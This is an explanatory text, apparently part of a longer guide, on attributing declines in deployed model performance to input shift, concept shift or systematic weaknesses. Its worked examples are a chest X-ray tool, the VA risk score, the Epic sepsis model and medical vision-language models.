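Prinster and colleagues tested this on data from a survey of medical spending, adding an artificial input shift that did not make the predictions less reliable. The unweighted method raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for a severe change in brightness but not for a mild one.

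Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly the methods detected concept shifts in three data sets. WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 cases on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test needed 537, 603 and 803 with the same limit on false alarms. The comparison favours WATCH somewhat, because WATCH can respond to any change in the pattern of errors, while the other test has to establish that the risk has risen. When they compared versions that limit how often false alarms occur on average, the advantage was smaller, and it vanished on bicycle rental data (156 cases against 154). Early versions of the paper contained an incorrect theorem. The corrected theorem adds an assumption, which the researchers say doesn't affect the experiments.

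The interpretation table works best when only one thing has changed. At the X-ray hospital, the input chart would probably signal because of the scanners. If the radiologists had also begun to confirm slight collapses, the weighted error chart might signal too. An investigator following the table would then blame an extreme input shift and overlook the concept shift. To find the concept shift, the hospital would have to compare its miss rate with the validated rate separately for each type of scanner.

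## Measuring how much each kind of shift contributed

The hospital's miss rate was 10 points above the validated 8%, and it used portable scanners three times as often as the validation sites did. To see how much of the rise comes from the scanners, the team sorts the 50 cases by scanner type:

| Type of scanner | Confirmed cases | Misses | Miss rate | Validated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
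| Portable | 30 | 8 | 27% | 20% |
| All | 50 | 9 | 18% | 8% |

The tool did as well as expected on fixed-scanner images and worse than expected on portable ones. The hospital therefore differs from the validation study in its mix of scanners and in its miss rate on portable images. To separate the two, the team can change one at a time. With the hospital's mix and the validated miss rates, the overall miss rate would be

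0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 20% = 14%

The change in mix accounts for 6 of the 10 points. The higher miss rate on portable images accounts for the other 4, raising the total from 14% to 18%.

The team gets a different answer if it changes the portable miss rate first and keeps the old mix:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 26.7% = 9.3%

Now the higher portable miss rate accounts for only 1.3 points and the mix for 8.7. Both orders are valid, but they give different results because a higher miss rate on portable images does more harm in a hospital that takes more of them. This joint effect adds 2.7 points, which count toward whichever change the team makes second.

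The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, averages the contributions over every possible order. With two causes, it splits the joint effect in half:

| Method | Mix of scanners | Miss rate on portable images |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 6.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Change the miss rate first | 8.7 points | 1.3 points |
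| Shapley value | 7.3 points | 2.7 points |

Some investigators prefer to fix the order in advance, as *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes for credit-scoring models. The lender first tests whether a change in the composition of its borrowers explains the decline, then whether an input shift does, and attributes the rest to the model. A fixed order is easy to audit, but the part attributed to the model then includes joint effects, chance, and anything the earlier steps failed to measure.

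Chance could explain the whole remainder at the X-ray hospital. At the validated miss rate of 20%, 30 portable images would produce 6 misses on average, and 8 or more about 24% of the time. The true miss rate on the hospital's portable images could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 46%, so the 4 points in the first row of the table could be anything from −5 to +16.

The scanner mix also makes the month as a whole look much less alarming. With 20 fixed and 30 portable images, the team should have expected seven misses instead of four. Nine or more misses would occur in about 26% of months with this mix, compared with 1.7% under the validation mix.

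### Comparing performance on shared inputs

Simple arithmetic is enough for one variable with two values. But most models have many inputs, and some combinations of them may occur in only one of the two data sets. Investigators cannot measure how the relation between input and correct answer has changed for those combinations.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the model's losses on a shared distribution, an artificial mix that favours inputs common in both data sets. They call the method DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition". If p(x) is how common an input is in the old data and q(x) how common it is in the new, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

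p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the old and new data, and let E_S mean an average over the shared distribution. The total increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- Harder common inputs: E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]
- Concept shift: E_S[R_new] − E_S[R_old]
- Inputs more typical of the new data: E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new]

For the X-ray tool, the shared distribution has 64% fixed-scanner images and 36% portable ones. The calculation moves from the validation study to the hospital in three steps:

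| Mix of scanners | Miss rates by scanner | Overall miss rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validated | 8.0% | |
| Shared | Validated | 10.4% | 2.4 points |
| Shared | Hospital's | 12.8% | 2.4 points |
| Hospital's | Hospital's | 18.0% | 5.2 points |

DISDE attributes 7.6 points to the change in mix and 2.4 to the change in miss rate, which is close to the Shapley split. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary, so adding them together is safer.

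When there are many inputs, the investigator can't calculate p(x) and q(x) directly and uses a domain classifier instead. The classifier estimates the probability that a case is new, assuming equal numbers of old and new cases. The investigator weights each old case by that probability and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that are easy to identify as old or new therefore count for little. The method needs correct answers for cases from both data sets, but it needs far fewer for new cases than training another model would.

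Cai and colleagues tested it on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. They trained one on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%, compared with 70% in West Virginia. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Without it, two people with identical records have different chances of having a job in the two states, which is a concept shift. In two further tests, they created input shifts by training models on too many young people:

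| Test | Harder common inputs | Concept shift | Inputs more typical of the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points |
| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 1.3 points, so DISDE identified the right kind of shift each time. When Cai and colleagues repaired the model by adding education and retraining it on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The model trained only on young people improved from 66% to 73% with data from all ages.

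In the last test, accuracy rose from 69% to 80% after Cai and colleagues gave more weight in training to the older people already in the data. They generally recommend collecting new data when the term for newer inputs is large, and reweighting when the term for harder common inputs is large. In this test the newer-input term was larger, but reweighting was enough. An investigator should therefore check whether the old data contain some of the difficult cases before paying to collect more.

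How a model represents its inputs also affects whether a loss counts as concept shift. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use from satellite images. One was trained normally, and the other was trained to represent old and new images similarly. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images. For the first model, DISDE attributed the whole loss to changes in the inputs. For the second, it attributed 5.3 points to concept shift, although the images and their correct labels were the same for both models. The second model's training had probably removed details that the model needed to tell land uses apart.

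### Shapley values and causal graphs

DISDE divides a loss between inputs and concepts but doesn't identify which inputs mattered. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to divide it among any number of changes. For each set of changes C, they estimate V(C), the rise in the model's loss if only those changes had happened. With n possible changes, the contribution of change d is

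Σ_C [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [V(C with d) − V(C)]

The sum covers every set C that leaves out d, and |C| is the number of changes in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in C come before d. With two changes, each fraction is one half, as in the X-ray example. The contributions always add up to the total change in loss, and a shift that reduces the loss has a negative contribution. The number of sets doubles with every additional change, so a long list of changes requires an approximation.

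The investigator chooses the list using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each item on the list is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. At the X-ray hospital, an arrow could run from how ill a patient is to the type of scanner, because staff image very ill patients at the bedside with portable scanners. If the hospital admits more very ill patients but chooses scanners by the same rule, the share of portable images rises because of the admissions. The graph lets the calculation attribute the extra misses to the admissions and not to the scanner rule.

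The investigator has to know the graph and observe all its variables. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the mechanisms can change independently and that the old data contain every kind of case found in the new data. They then reweight the old cases to imitate each set of changes.

A wrong graph can give a very different answer. One of their simulations has an outcome Y that equals a slope times an input X, plus noise, and a model that always predicts 0.9 × X. Suppose X has a variance of 0.5, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the slope falls from 1 to 0.5 while X keeps the same distribution. The model's mean squared error rises from 0.255 to 0.330. With the correct graph, in which X causes Y, the method attributes the whole increase of 0.075 to the changed relation between them:

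| Assumed graph | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y (correct) | Distribution of X | 0.000 |
| | Distribution of Y given X | +0.075 |
| Y causes X (wrong) | Distribution of Y | −0.060 |
| | Distribution of X given Y | +0.135 |

An investigator who used the reversed graph would conclude that a change in the outcomes had helped the model and that a change in how the inputs look had hurt it by almost twice the actual decline. Both contributions misstate the cause, but they still add up to 0.075, so the investigator couldn't detect the mistake from the total. Zhang and colleagues point out that one generally can't determine the arrow's direction from data alone.

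Ignoring the connections between variables can hide a cause completely. In a test with coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues changed how strongly colour predicted the label, a relationship that one of the models relied on. Using the correct graph, they attributed the loss to that change. When they considered each variable's distribution separately, they attributed none of the loss to colour, because each colour was as common as before.

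In their hospital example, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. The training data came from the American Midwest, with many older patients removed to create a known shift, and the test data were 250 cases from the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and actual outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this increase to age. When they collected more older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the increase was 36.6% smaller. This is evidence that age was one cause, but nobody can check the 29.5% figure, because real differences between the two regions also contributed by unknown amounts.

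With so few cases, the percentage could be far off. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the true contribution of a concept shift was 0.169. With 200 cases, their method's typical error was about 0.18, larger than the contribution itself. The error was still about 0.12 with 10,000 cases and fell to about 0.04 with 50,000. They describe the work as a proof of concept and recommend further evaluation before anyone uses the method in practice.

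### Finding the patients and variables behind a decline

An average can also hide a large decline in a small group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right for 85% of patients at one hospital and 83% at another. A two-point drop may not matter clinically, but it could be the average of a 20-point drop for a tenth of the patients and no change for the rest.

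Their framework, SHIFT, replaces estimates of each cause's contribution with yes-or-no tests, which generally need less data. The investigator first chooses the smallest subgroup size that matters and the largest tolerable decline in performance. SHIFT then uses half of the data to find a subgroup whose performance seems to have declined by more than that, and the other half to test whether it has. Using separate data protects the test from selection bias. SHIFT runs separate tests for input shift and concept shift, which Singh and colleagues call "outcome shift". Within each subgroup, it splits the decline between the two shifts by changing the inputs first, the order that gave 6 and 4 points for the X-ray tool.

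If a test finds an affected subgroup, the investigator then tests which variables could explain the decline. For each variable or small set of variables, the hypothesis is that a shift in it accounts for the decline in every subgroup, to within the tolerated amount. It remains a candidate explanation unless the data contradict that hypothesis. With few cases, the test will rule out few candidates, so a long list of them may only mean that the sample was small.

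Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, doesn't need a detailed causal graph, but it does need large samples. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each site, SHIFT detected an input shift confined to a subgroup in 94% of runs and a concept shift in 56%. The two general-purpose tests they compared it with detected the concept shift in 26% and 6% of runs. A negative result from SHIFT, even with thousands of cases, therefore doesn't rule out a concept shift in a subgroup.

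They also studied a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. It was trained on 3,166 people in Nebraska, and its accuracy was 13.7 points lower among 12,000 people in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana sample, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and it identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Using those variables to update the model only for the affected people raised the AUROC in Louisiana from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.73. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the narrower update is uncertain.

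Their most useful case for a failure investigation is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital (7,468 cases) to one that serves mainly poorer patients (6,515 cases). Using SHIFT, they found a subgroup of about two-fifths of the patients in which an input shift was linked to a fall of 15.4 points. The number of earlier emergency visits was the main suspected source of both input shift and concept shift.

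If a variable seems to contribute to both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed. Singh and colleagues examined how the hospitals had extracted the data and found that they had counted emergency visits differently. After the researchers corrected the count, the decline from input shift was no longer statistically significant. The cause was thus a fault in a connected system, which had appeared in the statistics as two kinds of distribution shift in the patients.

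Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the variables behind a concept shift in another way. Their method, SGShift, leaves the old model h(X) in place and adds the smallest correction that makes it fit the new data:

g(E_new[Y|X]) = h(X) + δ_1 X_1 + δ_2 X_2 + ...

For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts the probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The method chooses the corrections δ by minimising

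average loss on the new data + λ × (|δ_1| + |δ_2| + ...)

The penalty λ pushes the corrections toward zero, and most become exactly zero. The variables whose corrections stay nonzero are the possible sources of the new errors. One version also fits a shared correction to the old and new data together. This correction accounts for errors the model was already making before the shift, so they are less likely to be mistaken for effects of the shift.

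Another version compares each variable with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no connection of its own with the outcome. To limit false positives, this version flags a variable as a possible cause only if the variable explains more of the change than its knockoff does.

Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three sets of medical records with artificial concept shifts, so they knew which variables had changed. When few variables had changed, the knockoff version ranked a changed variable above an unchanged one 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 64% to 83% for the competing methods. In one data set, the knockoff version found over half of the changed variables with 100 new cases and over 85% with 500, while wrongly selecting 5% of the unchanged ones. These samples are much smaller than SHIFT needs, but the question is narrower because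 the investigator has to assume that there is a concept shift to explain.

They also applied it to real records of COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant arrived. Respiratory failure ranked first as the likely source of the shift. Its correction was negative, meaning that it predicted hospital admission less strongly after Omicron. This agrees with evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. But this agreement is weaker evidence than the artificial tests, because people can often find a plausible explanation for whichever variable ranks first.

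In the unaltered records, correcting fewer than a third of the variables recovered 90% of the lost performance, while reweighting for input shift recovered at most 15%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that input shift alone can't explain the declines. But they say the reweighting probably failed because the samples were too small, so its poor result doesn't rule out a larger contribution from input shift.

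### The Veterans Health Administration's risk score

Few studies have tried to explain performance drift in a model used daily across a country. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk that a patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days. They recalculated one score per veteran for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with the veteran's outcome by the following March. The data cover 7.2 million veterans and 27.8 million scores. The model kept its original coefficients, which came from 2016 data.

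They counted veterans at or above the 90th percentile of risk as flagged:

| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who entered hospital or died | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Share of those veterans whom the score had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged veterans who entered hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of all other veterans wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The last change corresponds to about 18,000 more false alarms a year. Scores did not decline significantly between 2016 and 2018, and the largest changes in the inputs came with the COVID-19 pandemic. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the decline.

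Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift to two changes. Fewer veterans entered hospital or died, and 19 of the model's inputs shifted. Most of these inputs describe how people use health care, such as office visits, telephone consultations and laboratory tests. The researchers retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, but the drift did not shrink. They still consider the inputs a possible cause. They did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

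Their published figures suggest that the fall in outcomes explains almost all of the decline. The score is a percentile, so it flags the top 10% of veterans every year, however many of them are going to become ill. If it had still caught 48.4% of the veterans with an outcome in the last year, as in the first, the correctly flagged would have been

48.4% × 2.97% = 1.44%

of all veterans. The other 8.55% out of the flagged tenth would have been false alarms. The share of flagged veterans with an outcome would then have been 1.44 / 9.99 = 14.4%, almost the same as the 14.3% that Kolla and colleagues observed. The false-alarm rate would have risen to 8.8%, which also matches. Removing inputs couldn't have prevented this, because any model that flags a tenth of the veterans and catches 48% of the outcomes would have declined equally.

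This calculation doesn't show why outcomes became rarer. Fewer veterans may have been seriously ill, which would be close to an outcome-rate shift. Alternatively, equally ill veterans may have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic, so that those with the same medical record were admitted less often, which would be a concept shift. Kolla and colleagues mention reduced hospital admissions under quarantine as a possible reason for the fall, but their data can't show how much of it came from people who needed care and didn't get it. If many veterans went without needed care, the score's "false" alarms would include some who really were at high risk.

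### What can make an attribution wrong

The methods work badly when the old and new data have little in common. Suppose the manufacturer had validated the X-ray tool on only four portable images. To predict the miss rate at the hospital, the team would have to let those four images represent 60% of the hospital's cases. One more miss among them would raise the portable miss rate by 25 points and the contribution of the scanner mix by 15. With no portable images, the team could not calculate the contribution. DISDE has the same limitation, and its shared distribution only restricts the comparison to the kinds of cases found in both datasets.

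Poor overlap can also make an input shift look like a concept shift. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) explains that some methods exchange models between the old and new data and treat a rise in errors as a sign that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. But a model also makes more errors on kinds of input it has never seen, even if that relation is the same. The paper's alternative measures how well the inputs distinguish old cases from new ones, and how much adding the correct answers improves this. An improvement indicates a concept shift. The method doesn't use the deployed model's errors, so it can't measure how many of them the shift caused.

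Unmeasured variables create apparent concept shifts, as education did in the employment test. The remaining misses on portable images could have the same explanation. Suppose the tool misses 40% of collapsed lungs when the patient lies flat for a portable image and 10% when the patient sits up. If a third of the validation patients lay flat, the average is the validated 20%. If 17 of the hospital's 30 did, the expected number of misses is

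17 × 0.40 + 13 × 0.10 = 8.1

which agrees with the eight that occurred. An investigator who recorded only the scanner type would report a higher miss rate on portable images, while one who also recorded the patient's position would find another change in the mix. The records that the hospital saved at the start therefore limit what any later calculation can separate.

The main obstacle for the X-ray hospital is a shortage of confirmed cases. It would need about 240 confirmed cases on portable images, or eight months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the portable miss rate from 20% to 27%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need more if the validated 20% is uncertain. Until it has enough cases, the team should report each contribution with its uncertainty, because 30 images are far too few to support a figure as precise as "27% of the decline" for a concept shift.

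Even a precise estimate of how much a shift contributed does not identify what caused the shift. The team may know that portable images account for most of the extra misses without knowing whether the hospital opened a new ward, lost a fixed scanner to repairs or changed its rules about moving patients. Singh and colleagues found the miscounted emergency visits only when they looked at how the hospitals extracted their data. To trace a shift to its source, a team needs maintenance records, software histories and interviews with staff.

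A large contribution from a shift also doesn't mean that the hospital should reverse the shift. The scanner mix contributed 6 points because the share of portable images rose by 40 points and the tool's validated miss rate is 15 points higher on those images (0.40 × 15 = 6), so improving the tool on portable images would also reduce the contribution.

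## Finding systematic weaknesses in the model

The X-ray tool's 20% miss rate on portable images predates its use at this hospital. The manufacturer measured it before release, but a customer who saw only the overall rate of 8% would not have known about it. To prove a systematic weakness, an investigator has to do more than list failed cases: define a kind of input, measure how often the model fails on it, and check whether the model failed on it as often at release.

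### From failed cases to a weak group

The investigator first looks for what the failed cases have in common, such as the scanner, the patient's position or the size of the collapse. They then collect every confirmed case with that feature, including those the tool got right. Eight of the nine misses came from portable scanners, so the investigator studies all 30 portable cases.

The tool missed 27% of the portable-scanner cases and 5% of the fixed-scanner cases. If scanner type made no difference, at least eight of the nine misses would still have come from portable scanners about 5% of the time. The hospital's data are therefore only suggestive, and they would be weaker evidence if the investigator had tried several features before settling on the scanner. A manufacturer can get a larger sample by collecting similar cases from all its customers.

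The next step is to test the same group in the original validation data. If the manufacturer used 400 cases, the validated rates correspond to 16 misses among 80 portable images and 16 among 320 fixed ones. If the true miss rates were equal, about 6 of the 32 misses would be expected among portable images, and the chance of 16 or more would be below one in 5,000. This is strong evidence that the weakness existed at release. If the tool had done well on portable images in the validation study, the investigator would look for something that had changed since.

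Sometimes nobody recorded the suspected feature. To test whether the tool does worse when patients lie flat, the manufacturer would have to ask radiologists to note the patient's position in each of the 80 portable images, without telling them which ones the tool missed. If the tool missed 11 of 27 patients lying flat and 5 of 53 sitting up, position would explain the failures better than scanner type does.

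### One weakness, two labels

The hospital's mix of scanners alone raised the expected miss rate from 8% to 14%. The 15-point difference in miss rate between scanners existed from the start, and the change in case mix exposed it.

"Model failure" and "distribution shift" are both correct descriptions. The tool has a repeatable weakness, missing one portable case in five, and the hospital takes more portable images than the validation sites did. Cai and colleagues' method would attribute these 6 points entirely to a change in the inputs, but only because it compares two sets of data and treats the model as fixed.

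The label matters because it affects who is expected to act. "Model failure" suggests that the manufacturer should improve the tool or warn its customers, while "distribution shift" suggests that the hospital should change how it uses the tool. Each side therefore has a reason to prefer the label that leaves the work to the other. It is better to record both facts with their numbers, and to add whether the manufacturer approved the tool for portable images and told customers about the 20%. A hospital could have predicted the 14% if it knew the rate for each scanner, but not from the average alone.

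### Changing one feature at a time

Portable images tend to differ from fixed ones in contrast, patient position and the number of visible tubes and wires, and the patients are often sicker. To find out which difference matters, the investigator changes one, leaves the rest of the image alone and runs the tool again.

Suppose the investigator adjusts the contrast of the 30 portable images to match a fixed scanner. Six misses become correct flags, and no correct flag becomes a miss. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all six were improvements.

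The investigator should also adjust images of patients without a collapsed lung. If the tool starts flagging those too, the adjustment has only made it more likely to flag any image. A second control is an equally large change that shouldn't matter, such as altering the contrast outside the lungs. Even a clear result shows only that the output depends on contrast, not why the model learned to depend on it.

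Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used this approach on small open models that answer questions about images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, and "yes" was correct for exactly half. They then repeated the test for collapsed lung on a second set of images, in which radiologists had outlined each collapse. They compared four models on each finding and left out a fifth because it answered "no" to nearly every question.

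| Model | Overall accuracy | Collapsed lungs found, first set | Collapsed lungs found, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 70% | 38% | 47% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62% | 67% | 86% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53% | 0 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 0 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

To check whether answers depended on the image, Kale and Bajwa swapped each X-ray for one from another patient with the opposite correct answer. They also made slight changes to rotation, brightness and compression that should not affect the answer. MedGemma changed its answers more often after a swap than after a slight change, by 42 percentage points, and Lingshu did so by 46 points. For HuatuoGPT and Qwen, the differences were only 9 and 8 points.

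The researchers also tested other explanations for the zeros. Qwen found no collapsed lungs with any of four wordings of the question, and neither failing model found any in a sample of 100 images at full resolution. A version of Qwen about ten times as large found 19 of the 432. When forced to answer in one word, HuatuoGPT found 79% of nodules but only 6% of collapsed lungs. The wording could produce a "yes", but the model's false alarms rose by about as much, so the result doesn't show that it recognised nodules.

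Finally, Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the models' internal calculations. It could detect collapsed lungs even in models that never reported one, so some of the information was present but did not reach the answer. A hospital without access to those calculations could have established the failure, but not that the information was partly there.

The two failing models were hardly more accurate overall than guessing, which should have been a warning by itself. MedGemma better shows how an average can mislead. It had the highest overall accuracy and found 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the images without it.

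### Chest drains as a shortcut

A model can also succeed for the wrong reason by relying on a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the correct answer in the training data but isn't evidence of it in the cases that matter. The best-known medical example involves collapsed lungs.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and found drains in 80% of them.

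| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model therefore worked best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A triage tool is meant to find patients with untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

The difference in AUROC doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, since untreated collapses might be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from two public collections, where a model predicted a collapsed lung with higher confidence when a drain was visible, even in patients without a collapsed lung. A feature-change test would go further by digitally removing the drain from some images and adding one to others.

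The same problem can occur without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted 643 hip fractures by type and found that a model detected 98% of them overall, but only 90% of the subtle ones and 91% of those in the neck of the femur.

### Searching for weak groups

Labelling types of case in advance is slow and covers only the types someone thinks of, while reviewing errors by eye depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern. Automatic searches try to avoid both problems. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering method to group images for which the model computed similar numbers just before its final answer, and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a person comparing the clusters would probably have noticed the drains. On X-rays of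 bones and joints, the method did not separate the types of case that the researchers already knew were difficult.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes one reason such searches can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore details of how an image was taken, so images with a harmful acquisition problem may not form a cluster of their own. Sorting cases by hospital records doesn't help either if nobody recorded the problem.

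Every search also finds groups that look weak by chance. Suppose a tool misses 8% of every kind of case, and an investigator divides 400 cases into 16 groups of 25. There is a 52% chance that at least one group will have a miss rate of 20% or higher. In practice, investigators try many more combinations, such as older women imaged on portable scanners at night, and pick the group with the worst results.

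The investigator should therefore write down a rule that defines the group, then apply it to cases not used in the search. In 25 fresh cases from a group with a true miss rate of 8%, a rate of 20% or more would appear 4.5% of the time. SHIFT includes this check because it searches one half of the data and tests on the other. Singh and colleagues note that most search methods estimate how badly the model does on a group but don't provide a confidence interval or a test.

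At the X-ray hospital, the manufacturer reported the portable group before the failures, so that group did not come from a search. The idea about patients lying flat came from looking for explanations afterwards, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

A developer may also want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. The classic estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 500 test sessions with a coding agent produced ten kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 2%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the betting approach described earlier to calculate an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks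 it. The bound applies to the mix of tasks the developer tests, or to another mix known in advance, so an unexpected change in use can still make a rare failure common.

### The Epic sepsis model

Investigators sometimes look for why a model got worse when it may never have been as good as its supplier claimed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The data end in October 2019, before the pandemic increased the model's alerts.

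Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers found 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare, the model flagged 18% of patients at the threshold Michigan used but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before use, and that the threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more misses. It could not have raised the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of threshold. Epic also told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is one for every 38 patients who set off an alert.

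Cai and colleagues cite the gap as an example of a model that does worse on new data. Differences between patients may have contributed, but Epic and Michigan also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores the model gave after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. According to Tech Brew (2021), he told Stat News, a health news outlet, that the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

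The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like a chest drain, an antibiotic order shows that a doctor has already suspected the disease. A model that relies on either can score well in a test and still give little early warning.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported. But the review included only three studies, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83, so the model may have worked as claimed at some hospitals. The Michigan study, which its researchers described as the first independent validation,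 shows that the model performed poorly there. It cannot show whether performance had declined, because it has no earlier Michigan result for comparison.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted a current international definition of sepsis, changed the type of model and let hospitals adjust it to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems:

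| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site. Epic changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of the old version's faults mattered most. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

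An average can also hide weaker performance in the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency patients who went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below the patients who did. This may be one reason the first version scored higher in the 2026 comparison, which included emergency patients, than in the 2021 study of hospital stays.

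### When the reference label is wrong

An apparent weakness may also be in the answers that investigators use to judge the model. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores for the same patients with three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
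| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A hospital that switched from the first definition to the last would record a fall of 0.09 even if neither the model nor the patients changed. Before investigating a decline, a team should check that both measurements used the same definition.

Individual labels can also be wrong. In the public chest X-ray collection, the labels come from radiology reports. Some images labeled as collapsed lung were taken after treatment, when the lung had expanded again but the drain was still in place. A model that reports no collapse on such an image is right, but its answer is scored as a miss. This may partly explain why MedGemma and Lingshu did better on the images that radiologists had outlined, although the two sets also differed in other ways. Wrong labels can't explain the failures of HuatuoGPT and Qwen, which found no collapsed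 lungs in either set.

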